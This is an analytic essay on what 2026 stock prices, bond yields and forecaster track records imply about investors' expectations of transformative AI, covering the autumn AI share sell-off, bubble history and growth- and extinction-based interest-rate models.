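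John Higgins of the consultancy Capital Economics made a similar argument in March. In Rogelberg (2026), *One AI bubble has already burst*, he said the bubble in valuations had already deflated, because technology shares had become less expensive relative to earnings, and that there may now be a rarer kind of bubble in the earnings themselves. A forward price-to-earnings ratio can't detect such a bubble, because the inflated earnings make the shares look cheap.

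A constant growth rate also can't represent the slump that many sceptics expect after a few more very good years. Suppose Nvidia earns $1 a share next year, its earnings grow by 30% a year for two years to $1.69, and they then fall to 87 cents and stay there. At a required return of 10%, those earnings are worth about $9.80 today. A price of 9.8 times next year's earnings is therefore compatible with profits that grow until 2029 and then fall by about half for good. An investor who believes that forecast can agree with every optimistic prediction for 2027 and still think the price is right.

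### What has followed earlier booms

Eugene Fama, the economist behind the efficient-market hypothesis, doubts that anyone can recognize a bubble in advance. He defines a bubble as an irrational rise in price that implies a predictable strong decline, and says statistical tests have found none. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested his claim on American industries. They found 40 cases since 1928 in which an industry's shares had returned at least 100% over two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market, and at least 50% over five years.

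Fama was right about average returns, which roughly matched those of the wider market over the next two years. But 21 of the 40 industries crashed, meaning that their shares fell by at least 40% at some point within two years. The risk increased with the size of the boom:

| Return above the market in the previous two years | Chance of a crash in the next two |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
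| 150% | 80% |

Industries whose shares have boomed can have a high risk of crashing and still earn ordinary returns on average, because some booms continue. Suppose 53 of 100 such industries lose 40% and the other 47 gain 88%. An investor who holds equal amounts of all 100 gains about 20%. American health care shares, for example, more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by an average of more than 65% a year for another three years.

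Even the industries that crashed usually rose first. On average, their shares gained another 30% after the industry met the definition of a boom, and peaked six months after that point. A sceptic who bet against them immediately would have faced large losses before the crash. Someone who bought at the same time and held the shares through the 30% gain and then a 40% fall would have lost 22%.

Greenwood and colleagues also found that booms were more likely to end badly when prices had become more volatile, when the rise had accelerated, when newer firms had risen more than older ones, and when companies had issued a lot of new shares. The last of these signs appeared in 2026, when American companies' net issuance of shares reached a record quarterly pace, according to Mint. Fast sales growth, which AI optimists often cite, did not distinguish the American booms that crashed from those that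 didn't.

Forty cases is a small sample, and the cases are not independent. Four come from the technology boom of the late 1990s, which the industry classification splits into software, hardware, electronics and measuring equipment. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) extends the data to 2024 and repeats the analysis on a separate collection of industries from 1871 to 1938. It obtains similar results but interprets them differently. Booming industries are volatile, so large losses and large gains both become more likely, and a boom does not reliably predict a crash.

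This history mainly helps put the AI sell-off in perspective. Share prices often fall 40% after a very large rise, both in industries that go on to transform the economy and in those that don't.

### How rational investors could produce a boom and a fall

A share can be worth more when investors are unsure about its growth. If they again require a 10% return and know that earnings will grow by 5% a year, the shares are worth 20 times earnings. If growth could equally well be 2% or 8%, the shares are worth 12.5 times earnings in the bad case and 50 times in the good one, for an average of about 31. Average growth is still 5%, but the good case adds much more to the value than the bad case takes away. If investors then learn that growth will be 2%, the price drops by 60%, even though they made no mistake in paying the earlier price.

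In 2006, the finance professors Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi used this effect to explain high technology valuations. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), they add a reason why prices might fall even when news about the technology is good. At first, companies use a new technology on a small scale. If it fails, most people's income is unaffected, and investors can spread the risk by owning other shares. Once the rest of the economy prepares to adopt the technology, its failure would hurt almost everyone at once. Investors can no longer avoid that risk by diversifying, so they require a higher return for bearing it, which lowers share prices.

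Good news then raises both expected growth, which pushes share prices up, and the required return, which pushes them down. If expected growth rises from 5% to 6% and the required return from 10% to 12%, the ratio falls from 20 to about 17. In their model, the growth effect is stronger at first but the required return matters more later, so the shares of a successful technology rise and then fall. Investors in the model never expect the fall, because they don't know in advance whether the technology will be one of the few that succeed. Historians see the pattern because they study mainly the technologies that did.

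Pástor and Veronesi find this pattern in the internet boom. Between 1997 and 2002, the volatility of the technology-heavy Nasdaq index tripled and its beta doubled. Beta measures how far a share tends to move when the whole market moves, so a higher beta means risk that is harder to diversify away. Railroad shares followed a similar pattern in the 1850s and fell further than other shares in 1857, about when large-scale adoption of railroads became likely.

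Gutierrez and Ready (2026) challenge this explanation in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*. They reran the model with the original code and found that prices fall only in a simplified version, where the economy has to decide on a fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a small piece of good news can change adoption from "never" to "now", and the required return jumps. If firms can adopt whenever they like, the same news only brings adoption slightly closer, and prices keep rising. Gutierrez and Ready also looked for falling prices while expected profits still rise, the pattern that would distinguish this theory from others. They didn't find it in the internet crash, when profitability and prices fell together, or in AI shares up to March 2026, when both were rising.

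By November 2026, AI shares did show that pattern, with prices falling while analysts raised their forecasts. Pástor and Veronesi's explanation therefore looks more plausible for AI than it did in March, but there are two objections to it. Analysts' forecasts may have lagged behind investors' beliefs. And if the economy's dependence on AI had made all shares riskier, old-economy shares should have fallen too. Instead, on 4 December most American shares rose while AI companies pulled the S&P 500 down by 1.2% during the day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026).

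### The sell-off of autumn 2026

AI shares fell in September, when industry leaders called for slower development, but then recovered, and Nvidia reached a record on 6 October. Several sell-offs followed that month. Prices at first rose after the American midterm elections on 3 November, because the Democrats' clear victory removed uncertainty and raised hopes of an end to the war in Iran.

The relief lasted one day. Voters had also backed restrictions on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and on 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5%, its largest drop in 19 months, as Martin reports in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* The memory and storage companies Sandisk and Micron lost 22% and 17% in a day. The cloud company CoreWeave lost 10% and stood 70% below its peak in May.

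On 8 November Nvidia's board announced an investigation into the relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman alleged to be a Chinese spy. He resigned, and on 12 November Nvidia's shares fell another 10% before trading opened. (Huang later told Congress that he did not believe she was a spy or that he had given her confidential information.) He returned to the job after 11 days, but the relief soon faded.

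Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each, and the price rose to $115. The next day, AI shares fell around the world. Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) reports that SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, fell 14.5% and Samsung fell 7%. On 24 November Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time, and early the next day they traded at about $81.90, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI rout continues as market exuberance fades* (2026).

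Share prices then partly recovered. By 1 December the S&P 500 had risen for three days in a row and was within 5.3% of its record, after falling more than 11% below it, according to Head Topics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery*. Nvidia's shares, which had nearly halved, were about 34% below their peak. Anthropic's shares closed at $110.76, up 35% in less than a week.

The recovery was incomplete in early December. Investors sold shares in chip makers on 2 December, though most other large companies' shares rose. On 4 December Nvidia fell by about 7% after a report that it would file its quarterly accounts later than usual, according to NDTV Profit's *US Stock Market Today*. The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was falling short of its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter. Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's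 gain* (2026) reports that the day's losses wiped out the market's gain for the week.

The falls varied enormously by segment:

| Shares | Fall from peak | Date measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 70% | 5 November | Martin |
| SK Hynix (memory chips) and SoftBank | about 65% each | 27 November | NDTV Profit |
| South Korean market (Kospi) | 48.5% | 27 November | NDTV Profit |
| American chip makers | 40.1% | 27 November | NDTV Profit |
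| Nvidia | about 34% | 1 December | The Business Times |
| Anthropic | about 29% | 25 November | BNN Bloomberg |
| Taiwanese market (Taiex) | 23.3% | 27 November | NDTV Profit |
| Japanese market (Nikkei) | 21.7% | 27 November | NDTV Profit |
| S&P 500 | 8.1% | 27 November | NDTV Profit |

The month was hardly a bad one for the American stock market as a whole, and the S&P 500 was still up about 8% for the year on 1 December. But shares in the companies most dependent on new data centers had lost more than half their value.

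### What caused the fall

JM Financial blamed borrowing costs, the political permission to build and the quality of the financing rather than weaker earnings. These three factors contributed to different degrees.

Borrowing costs had risen, with the yield on ten-year American government bonds reaching 5.04%. On 4 December investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its main interest rate from a range of 3.75% to 4% the following week, according to newmoney's *Wall Street*. A higher required return lowers every share price, but it can't account for most of Nvidia's fall. If expected growth had stayed at 6%, the required return would have had to rise from 10% to 16.2% to bring the ratio down from 25 to 9.8. That increase of 6.2 percentage points is larger than the whole yield on a ten-year bond. Higher borrowing costs do more harm to companies such as CoreWeave, which need new loans to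 keep expanding.

The ballot results are the most likely trigger for the November fall, because the selling began within two days of the vote. They also fit the pattern of losses on 5 November, when large technology companies that already had data center capacity held up relatively well and companies that depended on new construction did badly. But restrictions in one place may only move projects elsewhere. Frank Flight of Citadel Securities expected some to shift to friendlier states, with delays and higher costs. A year's delay can ruin a builder with large debts, even if the data center eventually opens.

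Nvidia's leadership crisis had a narrower effect. When Huang resigned, shares in AMD and Broadcom, which sell competing chips, rose by 2% and 1.4%. Investors who had lost confidence in AI as a whole would have had little reason to buy those shares. CoreWeave fell by 13.6% that day. Nvidia finances many of its smaller customers, and investors feared that a new chief executive would be less willing to do so.

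That fear links the governance trouble to the larger worry about financing. Nvidia had guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data center leases, and its stakes in private companies had risen to $47.9 billion. In a Dow Jones report republished by Morningstar, Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies said that investors were selling because they feared, without compelling evidence, that AI spending had peaked. He thought Nvidia's withdrawal could remove the most speculative part of demand for computing. Falling share prices can also contribute to such a withdrawal, because companies that sell shares to raise money get less for each one.

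Doubts about whether AI spending will pay off lay behind all of this, and the report about OpenAI's revenue strengthened them. The report is also the only cause clearly connected to capability. *MÄRKTE USA/Abgaben erwartet*, a Dow Jones market report, attributes OpenAI's difficulty largely to the disappointing debut of its newest model, GPT-6.2. That is weak evidence of a general slowdown because it concerns one model from one company, whose customers may have preferred a rival's. The news also came a month after the selling began.

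Other capability news in those weeks suggested the opposite. METR published its finding that time horizons were lengthening rapidly on 20 November, the same day AI shares fell around the world. On 1 December Anthropic said that its models had found a theoretical way to solve mathematical problems that much encryption depends on, though nobody can yet use it for a practical attack. Its shares fell more than 4% before closing 4% higher. Investors may have worried about regulation or been impressed by the mathematics, but the price movement is not enough to tell which.

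The sell-off is therefore good evidence that investors became less certain who would pay for AI, but it barely supports the claim that AI had stopped improving.

### When investors feared AI was too capable

Earlier in the year, some shares fell for the opposite reason. Companies such as Salesforce and ServiceNow sell business software by subscription, often for each employee who uses it. If an AI agent can do the work directly or write a replacement program cheaply, customers may need fewer subscriptions. By late March both companies had lost about 30% of their value since January, in a sell-off that traders nicknamed the "SaaSpocalypse", from SaaS, short for software as a service.

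A drop of about 1.5 percentage points in expected long-term annual growth would be enough to explain a 30% fall in share price, so such a fall does not mean that investors expected these companies to disappear. If a share costs 30 times earnings and the required return is 10%, the implied growth is 6.7% a year. At 21 times earnings, it is 5.2%.

The software sell-off shows that investors took agents seriously, though it doesn't prove that agents can replace the software. It also makes AI harder to judge from a broad index, because the same belief that AI is becoming very capable raised chip makers' share prices and lowered those of software companies, and the average could hide both reactions. Low valuations in the two groups may also reflect contradictory fears, since chip makers suffer if demand for AI disappoints and software companies suffer if AI succeeds.

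### Why faster growth may not raise share prices

If investors came to expect AI to make the economy grow much faster, the average share price could fall. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save today, so companies have to offer them a higher return. In a standard model, each extra percentage point of economic growth raises the required return by γ percentage points, where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer.

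Suppose the economy and company profits both grow by 2% a year and investors require a return of 8%. Shares are then worth 1/(8% − 2%), or about 16.7 times earnings. If growth doubles to 4% and γ is 2, the required return rises by four points to 12%, and shares are worth 12.5 times earnings, a quarter less. If γ is 0.5, the required return rises to 9%, and shares are worth 20 times earnings. Faster growth can therefore lower or raise share prices depending on γ, and economists do not agree on its value.

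Comparing chip makers' share prices with those of other companies avoids part of this problem, because a higher required return affects both. If a chip maker's profits also doubled at once in the γ = 2 example, its shares would rise by half while the average share fell by a quarter. A large gap like this is better evidence than the level of the whole market that investors expect an AI boom. The evidence is still imperfect, because AI shares may be riskier than others and competition could reduce chip makers' profits even in a boom.

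Many of the gains from AI would never appear in share prices, because most of the benefit goes to users, as Nordhaus found for earlier innovations. A patient who gets an earlier diagnosis or a family that pays less for legal advice is better off even if no company's shares rise.

A stock index also omits companies whose shares do not trade publicly, such as OpenAI. Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly until 19 November, so investors who thought highly of Claude could invest in it through the stock market only indirectly, for instance by buying shares in Amazon or Alphabet, which owned stakes in Anthropic. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, later in December. The index will then move partly with Anthropic's share price, even if investors' opinion of AI stays the same.

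## What interest rates say about AI

Bonds are in some ways a better guide than shares to what investors expect from AI. A government bond pays fixed amounts on fixed dates, so its price doesn't depend on which AI company wins or how much profit competition leaves the winner. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until the last payment, so a lower price means a higher yield. Subtracting expected inflation from the yield gives the real interest rate, which depends partly on how much richer people expect to become and whether they expect to be alive.

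Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that transformative AI would raise long-term real interest rates whether it went well or badly. They define transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or causes human extinction. People save less if they expect to become much richer or to die, and this raises the return they require on their savings.

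### How growth and extinction enter the rate

In the standard model, the real interest rate is:

r = ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²v

Here r is the real interest rate, and ρ (rho) measures impatience, the return people require for waiting a year even if they will be no richer. People expect consumption to grow at rate g, and γ is again how quickly an extra dollar loses value as they get richer. The annual risk of extinction is δ, and v is the variance of growth, the square of its standard deviation. More uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate because people save more to guard against bad outcomes, in which an extra dollar matters most.

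Suppose ρ is 1% and γ is 2, with no extinction risk and no uncertainty. Growth of 2% a year then gives an interest rate of 5%, and growth of 10% gives 21%. An extinction risk of 1% a year would add one percentage point. Uncertainty hardly matters in normal times, since a standard deviation of two points in growth lowers the rate by only 0.08 points. With AI it could matter a great deal. If people expected growth to average 10% with a standard deviation of 30 points, the rate would be 3%, lower than in the ordinary economy.

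The yield on a long bond is roughly the average of the rates for all the years until it matures. If everyone knew that growth would jump from 2% to 10% in year 20, a 30-year bond would yield about 10.3%, the average of twenty years at 5% and ten at 21%. If the chance of the jump were only 10%, the bond would yield about 5.3%. The table gives other probabilities, and the same calculation for extinction:

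| Probability | 30-year yield if the event is 10% growth from year 20 | 30-year yield if the event is extinction within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| 25% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 12.7% |
| 100% | 10.3% | the bond is worthless |

A small chance of a jump in growth has little effect on a bond's yield because the bond keeps most of its value if the jump doesn't happen. A promise of one dollar in 30 years is worth about 22.3 cents today if growth stays slow and 4.5 cents if it jumps. A 10% chance of the jump lowers the price to about 20.5 cents.

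Ordinary events can easily hide a change of 0.3 points. In the blog post that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish note that the American 30-year real yield rose from −0.4% to 1.6% during 2022, probably because of inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Long yields can therefore be good evidence that investors don't consider an AI boom or extinction nearly certain, but they provide little evidence of whether investors put the chance of either at 5% or 20%.

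A more detailed calculation in the blog post sets γ at 1 and assumes 30% growth after transformative AI arrives, with a 15% chance that it kills everyone instead. Without the prospect of such AI, the model gives a 30-year rate of 2.8%. The rate rises to 5.9% under a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at about 45%. A 50% chance by 2032 adds 6.5 points. Real rates in Chow and colleagues' data had never gone above 5%, so they concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years.

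That is reasonable if it means that investors thought such an early arrival was less likely than not. But a 20% chance by 2043 raises the model's rate by only 1.1 percentage points, and a 10% chance raises it by 0.5. The model's rate without AI was 1.2 points higher than the actual yield at the end of 2022, an error larger than either effect.

### Whether growth really raises interest rates

To test the formula, Chow and colleagues needed to measure real rates, which is difficult because most bonds pay fixed sums regardless of inflation. They used the yields on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, and separately calculated real rates by subtracting professional inflation forecasts, which cover 89 countries, from ordinary yields. By both measures, real rates tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth, and to rise when forecasters raised their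 growth forecasts.

On average, the ten-year real rate rose by about half a point when expected growth rose by one point. That implies a γ of about 0.5, a quarter of the value in the example above. With γ at 0.5, even certainty that growth would jump to 10% in year 20 would raise the 30-year yield only from 2% to 3.3%. The true response may be stronger, because errors in measuring expectations tend to make a relationship look weaker than it is, and Chow and colleagues put little weight on any single estimate. Still, if interest rates respond this little to growth, low yields are much weaker evidence against an AI boom.

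Expected growth also explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. Earlier studies, which mostly used shorter-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation, found a modest or even negative relationship between growth and rates. The 2023 paper concludes that faster expected growth causes higher rates, but most of its evidence is correlational, and its planned test of causation, using patent announcements, was unfinished.

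Nobody has good data on how interest rates respond to the risk of human extinction. The closest evidence concerns individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies suggest that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future, but they don't show that a remote danger to everyone would have the same effect.

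### Two readings of low rates

Chow and colleagues offered two explanations for the low interest rates of early 2023. Investors might be right that transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years, in which case other people should move their forecasts in the same direction. Or investors might be badly underestimating it, which would mean long-term bonds were overpriced.

The second possibility would involve a lot of money. If all yields rose by three percentage points, the $17 trillion of American government bonds in private hands would lose about 12% of their value, or $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of that loss would come from bonds with more than ten years to run. Chow and colleagues thought it unlikely that professional investors would pass up such a large profit. They treated the low rates as a useful prior for estimating when advanced AI will arrive, alongside the technical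 evidence.

### Why a correct bet might not pay

Critics reply that someone who expects extinction gains nothing from being proved right. Suppose a trader is sure that AI will kill everyone in 2040 and bets on higher yields by selling borrowed bonds. If other investors never agree with her, the bet ties up her money until 2040, when the money becomes useless. A bet on enormous growth has a milder version of this problem, since it pays most when she is already rich.

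Chow and colleagues answer that the bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, which could happen years before AI arrives. If they did so in 2035, the trader would have five years to spend her profit. Chow and colleagues estimate that a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value if yields rose by three percentage points. The trade can still fail if yields first fall and the trader can't keep her position open, or if AI takes over so suddenly that the market has no time to react. They add that someone who expects extinction can also borrow and spend now, without waiting for anyone else to agree.

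In practice, borrowing is a poor way to bet on extinction from AI. Individuals can't borrow at the government's interest rate, lenders usually demand collateral, and a few worried people spending their savings would barely affect a market worth trillions of dollars. A well-informed minority could therefore be right about extinction without moving bond yields. But if most savers expected extinction, they would save less, and rates would rise even if nobody placed a bet. Low yields are thus better evidence of what savers in general believe than of what the best-informed traders know.

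### If the gains go to a few people

The formula treats everyone as one average saver. If AI makes a small group very rich, everyone else may have as much reason to save as before, or more if they expect to lose their jobs. Chow and colleagues reply that the people with the most wealth have the most influence on asset prices, so the winners' reluctance to save would dominate. They also doubt that the economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting.

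Caleb Maresca of New York University assumes in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) that the income workers now earn will shift to AI, and that each household will control a share of the AI according to its wealth when the technology is invented. Households therefore compete for wealth beforehand. They accept a lower return on productive capital because owning it has strategic value, but interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. If this model is right, low rates are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect such AI soon.

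Maresca's later paper finds the opposite. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduces its abstract in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his baseline case, AI that can do most human work raises economic growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors require for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if firms adopt the technology very quickly.

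A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose workers and owners each do half of the economy's consumption. The owners' consumption grows by 22% and the workers' doesn't grow, so the total grows by 11%. With ρ at 1%, the workers would accept an interest rate of 1%. The owners would normally want to borrow until the rate was much higher. With γ at 2, they would accept 1% only if the standard deviation of their consumption growth were about 47 percentage points, because that much risk would make them want safe bonds too. The example works only if the owners' gains are very risky or something prevents them from borrowing against those gains.

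A Blockworks newsletter quotes a description of Maresca's two papers as bracketing "the range of theoretical possibilities". That range is wide enough that low yields no longer rule out that people expect a boom, though they may still rule out that people expect one that is large, safe and widely shared.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on rates depends on the kind of growth. Someone with ten times as much of the same food and clothing has little use for another dollar, but someone who can buy a new treatment for ageing may want every dollar available. Chow and colleagues accept that rates might not respond to growth if new products kept extra money as valuable as before, or if people cared only about how rich they were compared with others. Neither exception applies to the effect that expecting extinction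 would have on rates.

### How bonds respond to new models

So many things affect the level of interest rates that isolating the effect of AI is nearly impossible. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025, revised July 2026) instead looks at how yields changed when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released new models. It covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

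Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on ordinary government bonds (Treasuries) and on inflation-protected ones (TIPS) both fell. This was surprising because the simplest version of the theory predicts that good news about AI raises yields.

Andrews and Farboodi classified releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. They counted a release as good news about the pace of progress if the median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved closer around it. The date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 good-news releases.

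Other news also moves bond yields, so they tested whether the pattern could be chance. In one test they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how often yields moved as much around those dates. In another they kept the release dates but shifted the record of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if the releases had no connection with yields, corrected for testing many bonds at once. The windows extend 15 or 30 trading days before and after each release.

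| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for good news and the shorter window, and weaker elsewhere. A third test compared the size of the change in the Metaculus forecast with that of the change in yields. The two were clearly related over 15 days but not over 30. The main result stayed statistically significant when Andrews and Farboodi removed any one date, but not when they removed certain pairs or trios. One of the dates was 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

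Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, which Andrews and Farboodi attribute to outsiders who had early access. But METR, one of those outsiders, received GPT-4.5 only seven days before its release. Rumours could have spread earlier, but they seem unlikely to have regularly moved one of the largest markets in the world. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares reacted consistently, although one might expect a release that changed investors' view of the whole economy to affect the main supplier of AI chips.

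### What the fall in yields could mean

If the formula is right, falling yields mean investors came to expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. An extreme outcome could be extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Either would make a bond worthless. With γ at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or some combination of the two. Changes in uncertainty seemed to matter little.

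These effects become implausibly large when added up. Over 30 releases, expected annual growth would have fallen by a total of 1.47 percentage points, in the same years that Wachter and Wachter infer a large boom from companies' investment. If a change in the probability of an extreme outcome explained everything, that annual probability would have fallen by a total of 2.93 percentage points. Investors would then have had to start with an annual probability of at least 2.93%, which compounds to about 45% over twenty years. A change in extinction risk also can't be the whole explanation, because it would affect the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds in the same proportion, and at long maturities the price of ordinary bonds rose more.

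Yields could also fall while investors expect faster growth, as in Maresca's model of unequal gains. Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI makes wealthy households richer, and that they buy more safe bonds because they save a larger share of what they receive. Howard Kung and colleagues suggest that faster growth would improve the American government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi find little support for this last idea, since the cost of insuring against an American default hardly changed around the releases.

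None of these theories explains why yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad news. The reason may be that the bad news wasn't very bad. When Andrews and Farboodi looked at a different Metaculus question, about whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 points even around the 13 disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

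Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed-weight models, which only their makers control, but rose around releases of open-weight models, according to a summary by Andrews and Farboodi. This difference may help to distinguish between the theories. Investors may expect closed models to concentrate the gains and open ones to spread them, which would fit Maresca's theory, though Björkegren's result doesn't prove it. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight at the time, yields still fell after good news, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

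Andrews and Farboodi's conclusion has become more cautious as their data have grown. The first version of their study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), covered only 2023 and 2024, did not separate good news from bad, and suggested that new models may have made investors more pessimistic. In September 2025, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* introduced a later version with the single word "No". The 2026 version concludes that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but leaves open whether they expect growth to rise or fall. The estimated fall in long-term rates per model release is also about a quarter smaller, 0.098 percentage points instead of 0.132, though the two figures come from different bonds and periods.

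### The rise in yields in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the yield on ten-year Treasuries passed 5%. The rise may reflect expectations of rapid AI progress, as Chow and colleagues predicted, but nominal yields also rise when investors expect more inflation or when governments and companies want to borrow more.

Inflation-protected bonds help to separate inflation from the other causes. If an ordinary ten-year bond yields 5% and an inflation-protected one yields 2.5%, investors expect inflation of roughly 2.5%, apart from small differences in the bonds' risk and ease of sale. If only the ordinary yield rises, the likely cause is inflation, but if both rise equally, the real rate has risen. In early December investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its interest rate, which central banks usually do to restrain inflation, so inflation was probably one cause.

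Even on a generous assumption about inflation, the rise in yields is too small to suggest that investors expect an AI boom. If they had expected inflation of only 2%, the Federal Reserve's target, the real ten-year yield would have been about 3%, compared with 1.6% at the end of 2022. If growth expectations alone caused that increase of 1.4 points, investors would have raised their forecast of annual growth by 0.7 points with γ at 2, or by about 2.6 points if yields rise 0.53 points for each point of expected growth, the average that Chow and colleagues estimated. Either would be a remarkable change, but both are far below the 30% growth by which Chow and colleagues define transformative AI.

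Borrowing for data centers could also raise real yields, whether or not the data centers prove useful. Alphabet and Meta alone planned to sell $180 billion of securities, though that is about 1% of the $17 trillion of privately held Treasuries that Chow and colleagues counted. The pressure on rates may be greater than this suggests, because technology companies that used to invest spare cash in bonds now spend it on chips. Andrews and Farboodi cite a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article as one source for the idea that AI investment could push rates up.

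Yields on inflation-protected bonds of different maturities can help distinguish heavy borrowing from faster growth. If the ten-year yield is 3% and the 20-year yield is 3.2%, the implied rate for the second decade is about 3.4%, because the two decades have to average 3.2%. Heavy borrowing in the next few years should mainly raise the rate for the first decade. If people expect rapid growth to begin in the late 2030s, that should mainly raise the rate for the second decade, and the ten-year yield alone contains almost no information about growth after 2036. With γ at 2, certainty of 10% growth throughout the second decade would raise its rate to 21%.

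Share prices also give reason to doubt that the rise in interest rates reflected hopes for AI. If investors had become more confident of an AI boom, they should have bought AI shares, but those shares fell much further than the rest of the market that autumn. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast episode recorded in March, before the sell-off, discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of growth. Inflation, monetary policy and the demand for borrowed money can explain most of the later rise, though a modest increase in expected growth could also have contributed.

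## How past forecasts about AI have turned out

People have forecast AI's benchmark scores, its effects on work and the economy, and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The same forecaster has often been right about one of these and wrong about another.

### Benchmark scores

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores predictions about AI and other possible threats to humanity that 169 people made in a 2022 tournament. Some were experts in those fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given that outcome a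 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that result and three benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen, which they expected to become much cheaper than it did.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had already solved three between them. If the 15 problems were a random sample, GPT-5.2's true success rate could be anywhere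 from about 15% to 58%. The experts' forecast for 2026 was too low, but 15 problems are too few to show that progress was five years ahead of their forecast.

In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the average since 2019. Doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours by December. The experts seem to have expected the older, slower trend to continue.

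People who follow AI closely did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey by the website AI Digest, whose 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected very rapid progress:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
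| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, and the model's 24% score on FrontierMath made 40% much easier for some of the forecasters to foresee. Even so, this group shows no general tendency to underestimate benchmark scores.

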